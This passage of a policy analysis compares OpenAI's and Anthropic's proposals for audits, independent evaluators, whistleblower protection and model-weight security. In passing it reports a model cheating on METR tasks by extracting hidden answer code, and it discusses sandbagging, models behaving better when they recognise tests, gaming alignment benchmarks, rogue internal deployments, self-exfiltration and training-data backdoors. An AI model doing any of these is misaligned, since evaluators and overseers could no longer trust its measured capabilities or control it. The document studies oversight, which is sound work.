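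OpenAI wants "enforceable consequences" for developers that fail to meet the transparency, reporting and safety obligations, and it opposes a blanket safe harbor from liability. Khan calls its position on safe harbor a stance rather than a standard, because the blueprint does not specify how careful a developer would have to be or who could sue.

An agency can only penalise a false statement that it learns about, so enforcement depends heavily on employees, who are well placed to notice a misleading report. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic shares the final, unredacted report with its regular-clearance staff, who can compare it with the public version. Staff can also report violations of the policy anonymously and, if they prefer, to at least one executive outside the responsible officer's chain of command. The policy bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop people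 raising safety concerns in public.

The June framework would turn some of this into law for every covered developer. Companies would need anonymous internal reporting channels for employees and contractors. They could not retaliate against anyone who reported in good faith to the agency, federal authorities or "other appropriate recipients", and they could not use contracts to prevent such reports. OpenAI's proposal would protect employees who take credible concerns to company leaders, regulators or other appropriate authorities, but it does not mention contractors. The people who used Anthropic's models without biological filters for eleven months were contractors. Separately, an outside tip alerted the company that a few of them had used models they were not supposed to have.

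Neither proposal clearly protects someone who goes to a journalist. Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of OpenAI's blueprint to legislate, since Congress can copy from existing laws on corporate fraud. But the blueprint doesn't define "severe risks" or "safety failures", so an employee would have to guess before speaking up whether a court would consider the concern covered.

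## What would an independent evaluator examine?

The two companies' proposals contain three kinds of outside review, all of which people sometimes call audits.

| Review | Main question | Who proposes it, and how often | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did the developer follow the rules and its own safety framework? | OpenAI, every year | Not specified |
| Technical assessment | How far have the riskiest capabilities advanced, and do the safeguards work? | OpenAI, periodically | CAISI |
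| Independent evaluation | How much catastrophic risk do the developer's models pose? | Anthropic, within six months of the law's enactment and regularly afterwards | The public |

OpenAI wants common standards for compliance audits so that one audit could satisfy several governments. Khan points out that such standards don't exist yet, and that a single set would be easier for the industry to shape.

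OpenAI proposes technical assessments because evaluations before each release may not show how capabilities change between releases. Organizations certified by CAISI would look first at progress towards recursive self-improvement, highly capable internal deployments, security, monitoring inside the company, and how well the related safeguards work. They would also check the developers' own measurements of self-improvement. The findings would go to CAISI, and OpenAI doesn't say that anyone would have to publish them.

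Anthropic's independent evaluator, by contrast, would publish its review of the developer's latest risk report, probably about twice a year.

### Passing an audit with a dangerous model

Suppose a fictional developer, Dogwood, has a safety framework that requires it to ask every new model 200 expert questions about biological weapons. If a model answers more than 80% correctly, Dogwood must add stronger filters before release. Its latest model answers 71% correctly, so Dogwood releases it with the ordinary filters.

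A compliance auditor checks that staff tested the version customers received, recorded the score accurately and obtained the required signatures. Dogwood passes because staff did all three.

An independent evaluator then gives the same model a search tool and several hours to work. The model can now find and correct mistakes in a long laboratory plan, an ability the 200 questions didn't measure, and the ordinary filters rarely stop it. The evaluator concludes that the risk is high. The auditor made no mistake, because Dogwood did run the test it had promised, but that test was a poor one.

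The technical assessments OpenAI proposes might also miss the problem, since biological weapons are not among their initial priorities. Under the proposal, CAISI's evaluation before release would have the best chance of catching it, if the model was capable enough to need one and CAISI finished in time.

Anthropic's proposal, by contrast, is weaker at detecting falsified results. If Dogwood's staff had changed a score of 84% to 71%, an auditor with the test logs could have found the change. An evaluator under Anthropic's proposal might notice it by repeating the test, but would have no explicit right to see the logs. The proposal relies instead on the developer's own annual certification, penalties for false statements and whistleblowers. A law that required both compliance audits and independent evaluations would cover more than either company's proposal.

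### What Anthropic's evaluator would receive and publish

Anthropic proposes giving the evaluator unredacted copies of the latest risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and "reasonable responses" to relevant questions. The published review would cover whether the report contains adequate information, whether its analysis is rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they matter, and whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim. It would have to address in particular the developer's overall assessment of each risk.

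Keeping these subjects apart helps because a report can reach the right conclusion for bad reasons. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR criticized the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

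METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It eventually agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. If the law had required the evaluator to report only whether it accepted the rating, readers would not have learned about the faulty survey.

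Anthropic's proposal doesn't explicitly give evaluators the right to interview particular employees or to test a model with its safeguards removed, though they might need to do both. Anthropic evidently expects some evaluators to use models without safeguards, because its security rules cover them. The word "reasonable" could also cause disputes over which questions a developer must answer.

### What the evaluator could not disclose

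Anthropic's proposal would bar evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information, including intellectual property, national security matters and details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They could generally publish anything else, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. The ban on keeping confidential material would reduce the risk of leaks, but it could also make it harder for evaluators to defend a finding later or compare successive reports.

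This would be a clearer rule than evaluators have now. METR worked under four different arrangements in 2026:

- The companies in a pilot study had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR called this an improvement, but said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.
- OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.
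- Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it made no redactions.
- Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's two November reviews, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing.

Under Apollo's terms for the assessment it is starting inside OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. The terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

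Anthropic's proposal doesn't say who would decide what information is confidential. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The proposed law might well have allowed all of these redactions.

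Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the purpose of an evaluator as giving the public a second opinion on material that the developer has good reason to keep secret. That opinion is useful, but readers have to take it on trust because they cannot see the material.

### How much access buys how much confidence?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in their January paper on frontier AI auditing, which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led. The levels indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

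| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with its filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to models' internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety documents; staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
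| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections of buildings; tests of the hardware; several independent teams | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

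At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. An AAL-2 audit would have a fair chance of catching Dogwood's altered score.

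AAL-1 and AAL-2 can reveal carelessness, but only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to deal with a company that is lying. Brundage and colleagues took the idea for AAL-4 partly from arms control, and think it may be needed to check compliance with an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

They also warn against judging a company by one part of it. For example, customers might be unable to get around a model's safeguards, while the company stores the model's weights on a poorly protected internal system. A test of the public product would miss this weakness and any risk from models the company uses only internally.

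Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 with some investment. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if developers and funders invested heavily.

The cost estimates are very uncertain: $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. $1 million is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which Anthropic's proposal would start to apply, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AAL-2 for companies of that size.

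Anthropic's proposal would fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The evaluator would see the unredacted safety documents that Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-2, but would have no guaranteed access to logs, computing records or employees.

### What recent evaluations found

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly at AAL-1. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do software tasks that the model completes about half the time.

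The model cheated too often for METR to measure its capabilities clearly, though the cheating was itself a useful finding. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes could overstate the model's capabilities, while counting them as failures could understate them, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly.

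Misalignment is harder still to review from documents. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which they describe as relatively lightweight, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Reviewers who see only the company's report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't discover an incident that the company left out.

METR had far more access for its autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. This looks closer to AAL-2, although METR examined one question rather than the whole company.

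METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The estimate relied on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

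METR's range extends well above and below Anthropic's early warning threshold. More time and access made the estimate better informed, but it was still imprecise.

The access did reveal a difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. A reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did. A required review of redactions could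 uncover this kind of omission.

Outside reviews can also arrive late. METR's May review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that its findings did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already described in a separate report in April.

### What testing can't establish

Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model has the ability, but failing may only mean that the evaluator gave it the wrong tools, poor instructions or too little time. Short evaluations are therefore better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this problem is growing, as abilities relevant to AI research get harder to measure.

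Rare behavior is difficult to find for a different reason. Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance that an evaluator sees no sign of it in 1,000 tasks is:

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks on average, an evaluator who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the behavior. If customers then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day. An evaluator who sees no dangerous behavior in 1,000 tasks can say, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 0.3%.

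Even that calculation is valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test, perhaps because the situation is too convenient or the details don't fit together, might behave better than usual. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model could recognize those too.

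Training may make this worse. If a developer corrects a model whenever it fails a safety test, the model may learn to behave well in general, or only to do well on that sort of test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. METR (2026) raised a related concern in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, meaning how likely it was to detect a problem if there was one.

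Evaluators have some ways around this. They can make tests more realistic, examine the model's internal workings for signs of sandbagging, or study what it did in real work. Apollo plans to look for attempts at subversion in OpenAI's records of internal use as well as in tests. A model has less reason to treat internal use as a test, but the records only cover situations that have already arisen, so they can't show how a model would respond to its first real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. All these methods require more access than AAL-1 provides.

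Cotra thinks the science can't yet support the current discussion of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled ways to measure loss of control, and companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. An evaluator's rating of that risk is therefore an expert judgment. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments whose basis is hidden. On that view, Anthropic's redactions in November both reduced public trust and prevented other researchers from using the evidence to improve on METR's methods.

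## Who could evaluate developers without depending on them?

Readers often have to take an evaluator's judgment on trust, so it matters who chooses and pays the evaluator. OpenAI would have large developers "retain" a compliance auditor every year, and Anthropic would have them "engage" at least one qualified evaluator, so under both proposals the developer would choose the evaluator and presumably pay it too. Khan points out that OpenAI's auditors would have the usual conflict of interest, because the company they audit would also hire and pay them.

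Suppose a fictional evaluator, Elm, has three clients that each pay it $2 million a year. If Elm tells the public that one client's models are too dangerous, it may lose a third of its income. If Elm is too lenient, it may face no consequences, because even a risky model may not cause a disaster for years and few outsiders can see the evidence Elm saw. This could affect even honest staff, who might give a client the benefit of the doubt on 20 close calls and believe they got each one right.

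An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes mainly from other donations, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office. But it gets a lot of free use of the companies' models, and its most informative reports rely on models and documents that only the developers can provide. Most of the proposed remedies deal with money, and few deal with access.

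### Rules on conflicts, licences and pay

Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial interest in the developer and whose reviewers have no major conflicts of interest. To qualify, evaluators would have to certify that they meet this definition, and they might have to disclose their funding, pay, shareholdings, board seats and past employment. The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in the autumn would also rely on self-certification.

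Anthropic's definition covers an evaluator's stake in a developer, but not the reverse. Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models, is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025. The investment may not affect Goodfire's work, but readers of its findings about OpenAI would want to know about it. Anthropic's definition alone would not exclude Goodfire, but if evaluators had to disclose their funding, readers could learn of the investment.

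Licensing would discourage evaluators from hiding conflicts of interest or doing careless work, because an agency could withdraw their licences. The agency would also set minimum qualifications. OpenAI has proposed a version of this, in which CAISI would certify technical assessors. But an agency could also use its licensing power to punish an evaluator for an unwelcome report, so evaluators would need a way to appeal.

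A cooling-off period would make someone who reviewed a developer's models wait, perhaps a year, before working for that developer. Similarly, American law generally bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit within the previous year. AI evaluation needs such a rule at least as much as accounting does, because people often move between evaluators and developers. For example, the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law has an author who is now at Anthropic and had an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. But a long waiting period would make evaluation a less attractive career, and there are already too few evaluators.

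Developers could pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, which would break the link between a particular report and a particular fee. Congress did something similar for accounting in 2002, when it created a board to inspect auditors and funded it with a levy on public companies. The sums needed are small for the largest developers. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue, at its August rate, would raise $65 million a year. Control of the fund matters more than its size. If the developers ran it together, evaluators might worry about annoying the whole industry instead of losing one client.

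Anthropic also suggests that government agencies rate evaluators, to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. The agencies might, for example, judge the rigor of an evaluator's public reasoning. That would be unfair to an evaluator whose best evidence the developer had redacted. METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research could have scored badly because it left out evidence that METR had wanted to publish.

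Agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment would prevent developers from choosing friendly evaluators and evaluators from winning more work by being friendly. OpenAI's blueprint includes neither ratings nor random assignment, but Khan recommends rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them.

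### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these remedies comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution every year. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

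The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system. For the other half, the economists changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to plants and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
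- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a standard when it did not. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

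Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly only where the new rules applied. This is probably the most useful result for AI policy, because it suggests that a government can't get honest evaluations just by finding reputable evaluators. The same people may report less honestly when a client controls their pay.

The experiment can't show how well each change would work alone. Random assignment and a fixed fee remove an auditor's reason to please the client, but they don't provide a reason to work hard. The repeat measurements probably gave auditors that reason, and Anthropic's proposal has no equivalent.

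Repeat measurements would be harder to interpret in AI. An engineer can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's. A second team could rerun an AI evaluator's tests and catch careless or invented results, but two careful teams might still disagree about the risk of losing control of a model, and nobody could say for certain which was right.

There are also far fewer clients, with roughly five frontier developers. If three evaluators were qualified to assess them, random assignment would give a developer a one in three chance of getting the evaluator it would have picked. Each evaluator would need months to learn how a company's systems work, so an agency that reassigned evaluators often would waste much of that knowledge.

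On the other hand, a small market makes it cheaper to check every review. Five developers with two reviews a year each would produce ten reviews. Repeating a fifth of them, as in Gujarat, would mean only two checks a year, too few to reveal a pattern, but an agency could afford to repeat all ten. At $1 million each, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately thorough audit, the ten reviews and ten repeats would cost $20 million a year.

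Credit ratings are a closer match in size because three agencies dominate the market. Bond issuers also pay for their own ratings. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a board would assign the rating agency for some complex securities. The commission did the study but never introduced the system. Random assignment worked well among hundreds of factories, but there is little direct evidence on how it would work among five AI developers.

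### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have acted before these rules are in place. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organizations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
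| Access | Company laptops, office space, and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor independently |
| What the company can do to a report | Require redactions in categories set in advance | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

On paper, Anthropic's terms are tighter. The categories of material it can redact include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal their contents. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives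 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

OpenAI's power to request a delay could matter a lot if the model goes on sale in the meantime. But an advantage of its arrangement is that four assessors with different methods are harder to influence than one. If OpenAI quarreled with Apollo over a report, the other three could notice and say so.

Anthropic had broader redaction rights over METR's November assessment than promised in the October announcement, perhaps because the work had begun in August. To mitigate this, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

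A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, the company refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. Its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepts that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls the decision a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing. If a parliamentary committee can't check METR's evidence, METR's independence matters even more.

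Gyges (2026) doubts METR's independence and argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants generally couldn't audit someone they had lived with or dated, and that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same standards. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and stresses that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

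METR has published findings that were unwelcome to the companies it evaluates, which suggests that they haven't captured it. In the spring it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had crossed its own warning threshold. But METR has agreed with Anthropic both times on the overall level of risk from automated research. It has not yet said that a finished model is too dangerous to use, so the arrangement remains untested in such a case.

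Gyges is right about revocable access. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but the law gives those examiners a right to be there, so a bank can't send them home. METR has no such right. Even examiners with legal authority can become too sympathetic to the banks they supervise. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, David Beim of Columbia Business School recorded staff complaints that colleagues deferred too much to those banks.

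Anthropic has a different kind of arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its income, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models, so it has a commercial reason not to alarm those customers. Accounting firms had the same problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most such services to the companies they audit.

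Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards for access or reporting and no settled funding system. It has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### How much evaluation can the field do?

Money has become less of a constraint for METR, the best-known evaluator. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each of METR's main lines of work. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That would fund 14 such lines of work for a year, though the commitments may be spread over a longer period.

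Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest much more, at least $400 million a year between them. If they do, most of the new money in the field will come from a developer and its business partner. Donations on METR's scale couldn't match that, which strengthens the case for a levy that somebody else controls.

Evaluators are scarce. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took a small team more than two months and answered only one question about the company. Apollo Research had at most a few dozen staff in 2025. Under the Joint Commitment, six companies are each supposed to hire an external auditor by December 31, and some will compete for the same specialists.

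A few skilled people with good access can still find serious faults in a developer's safeguards. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks, with similar results. But it takes many more people to give any confidence that a whole company's safeguards work.

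Evaluators are also limited to developers that cooperate. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, but not xAI. A developer that refuses will probably be the one outsiders most want to examine, and no amount of funding would give evaluators access without a law requiring it.

Among government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute is the best established. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. For 2024, the US Congress set aside no more than $10 million for its American counterpart, the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. Khan estimates that a draft House bill would raise this to about $100 million a year. She thinks the main costs would be specialist staff and secure facilities for classified work, and that computing power would be a minor expense because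 running a finished model is much cheaper than training one.

### California's two bills

California's legislature tried to build up this market by passing SB 813 and AB 1405, two of the four bills that OpenAI endorsed in September. Governor Newsom signed two of the four, which may or may not include either of the bills on evaluators.

AB 1405 would register auditors and address their conduct and conflicts of interest, so it is closer to the certification and disclosure that Anthropic proposes. SB 813 would designate assessment organizations and address whether they are competent enough for their findings to be trusted. Neither bill provides for choosing a particular developer's evaluator, which was central to the experiment in Gujarat.

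SB 813 also shows how a designation can create a new conflict. An early version, from 2025, would have given developers a defense against some lawsuits if they passed such an organization's review. That defense would have been worth a lot of money, so developers would have had a strong reason to seek the least demanding organization willing to certify them.

Lehane wants consistent federal standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. There is a good argument for this, since an evaluator shouldn't need a different licence in every state to read the same confidential documents. But Congress has not set these standards, and a California register could at least show how many qualified evaluators exist.

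### Could the government evaluate models itself?

Khan questions whether private evaluators should do this work. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud computing services because there are too many for officials to inspect themselves. With about five frontier developers, that reason mostly does not apply. She argues that government evaluators could start sooner than a new private industry, would not depend on fees from the companies, and could work more closely with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. She accepts that a mixture of public and private evaluators may make sense if the number of models grows.

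Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency would ideally be able to do everything an independent evaluator does, and could eventually replace private evaluators. OpenAI would leave audits and periodic assessments to private organizations.

A public evaluator would find hiring difficult because most federal salaries stop just below $200,000, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. OpenAI suggests using the special hiring rules Congress created for its semiconductor program, but Khan says these would speed up hiring without closing the pay gap. A government can still attract such people. The UK institute's chief scientist came from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer from OpenAI. Because its staff may come from developers, a public evaluator needs cooling-off periods and rules on shareholdings as much as a private one does.

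Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would also have to do several new things at once: evaluate models, write standards, certify assessors, coordinate with other agencies and foreign governments, and work out how to measure recursive self-improvement. Khan warns that new agencies often disappoint when they have to build so many functions that need the same few experts at the same time. Congress could reduce this risk by giving CAISI the evaluations first and adding the rest later.

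Political pressure is a more serious objection. A government evaluator would be independent of the developers but not of the president. The administration restricted Anthropic's models in June while it was in a legal fight with the company. An official evaluating Anthropic's next model would know this and might worry about the consequences of a favorable report. The same official might hesitate to criticize a company the president liked.

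Congress could make such pressure harder to hide. It could require CAISI to publish its methods, apply the same tests to every developer and give its director a fixed term. It could also give one private evaluator, paid from a levy, a legal right to examine the same models and documents and publish its own review. A developer could then not end an evaluator's access because of a bad report, and the administration could not easily suppress or distort a finding that the other evaluator had the evidence to confirm. Funding both evaluators to cover five developers would cost very little compared with what the companies spend on training a single model.

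## How would model weights and training systems have to be protected?

An attacker who broke into a frontier developer might copy the weights, learn the company's training methods or tamper with the systems that train its models. Copying the weights does the most immediate damage because it gives the thief a finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, explains that the thief would then need only computing power and the model's architecture, which an expert might be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

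A ban on deployment binds only the developer, so someone who stole the model's weights could still run it. Theft would also defeat every other rule that relies on the developer to filter requests or switch a model off. Catching the thief would not recover copies already passed on to others.

Training methods are worth stealing too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report, note that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor that stole two years of improvements could train an equally good language model with an eighth of the computation. A developer has some chance of noticing the theft of weights, because they fill terabytes, but an employee can explain a training method in a short phone call.

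An attacker with access to the training systems could also change the weights without stealing them, perhaps by adding training data that teaches the model a hidden behavior. The developer might then test and release the model without realizing it had been altered.

Insiders already have access that criminals and other outside intruders would have to gain. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages of documents about the company's AI chips and data centers. Governments can also recruit an employee while their hackers attack the network. A misaligned model could be an insider threat too, if it sabotaged research or copied itself elsewhere.

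### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic's proposal would require developers to have a security program that covers the weights, the systems that train and run models, trusted partners' access and internal development processes. The program would have to protect against threats from outsiders and insiders, and be stronger where a theft would do more harm. The developer would describe it in general terms in its public safety framework and give the government agency detailed documentation on request.

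Developers would also run regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in as a real attacker would. The tests would cover the weights, secret training methods, training systems and insider threats. The developer would have to tell the agency what categories of problem the testers found and its progress in fixing them, though not necessarily the findings themselves. Later, government agencies might try running some of these tests themselves or jointly with the developers.

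Developers would get channels for warning the agency and one another about distillation. Like evaluators, anyone else outside the company with early or privileged access that could be misused would have to match their security to their access.

OpenAI's only sentence on the subject asks for cybersecurity and insider-threat protections for "unreleased model weights". This could mean the weights of models not yet on sale, or all weights the developer has not published. The second reading makes more sense, because a thief would also want the weights of a model that customers can only use through OpenAI's servers. The requirement doesn't mention training methods, distillation or evaluators' security, but the periodic technical assessments OpenAI proposes would cover model security.

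Both proposals have gaps in enforcement. OpenAI wants companies to report unauthorized access to sensitive weights, but its incident rule covers only deployed models, so the theft of an unreleased model's weights might not have to be reported. Anthropic would make any theft of a covered model's weights reportable, but it doesn't list poor security among the failures that could lead to civil penalties, so a developer that honestly described a weak security program might face no obvious penalty until its weights were stolen.

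Neither company names a standard that an inspector could measure a developer against. Anthropic's proposal calls for a security program that is "robust" and "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but leaves the developer to decide what those terms mean. Two developers with equally dangerous models could both comply even if one had prepared for attacks by a foreign intelligence agency and the other only for attacks by ordinary criminals.

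This is defensible, because a list of technical measures in a statute would go out of date, particularly now that AI models can find software vulnerabilities in large numbers. But a law could still be specific by naming the kind of attacker that a developer must be able to stop, and RAND had already worked out a way to do this.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 report, including government specialists and security staff from frontier developers. The report defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop and gives a sample set of measures for each.

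| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; records of who used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; a program to detect disloyal staff |
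| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The limit on how fast data can leave gives the security team time to notice a theft. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the system holding them can send out at most 1 megabyte per second, copying all of them would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, even if the thief had the whole connection. The same limit would allow about 250,000 tokens of text per second. That is plenty for a research team, but a popular chatbot would need many copies of the model, each with its own limit.

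RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and fairly painless, while others thought it would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights, and some said the weights could never be secure unless that number fell to the low tens.

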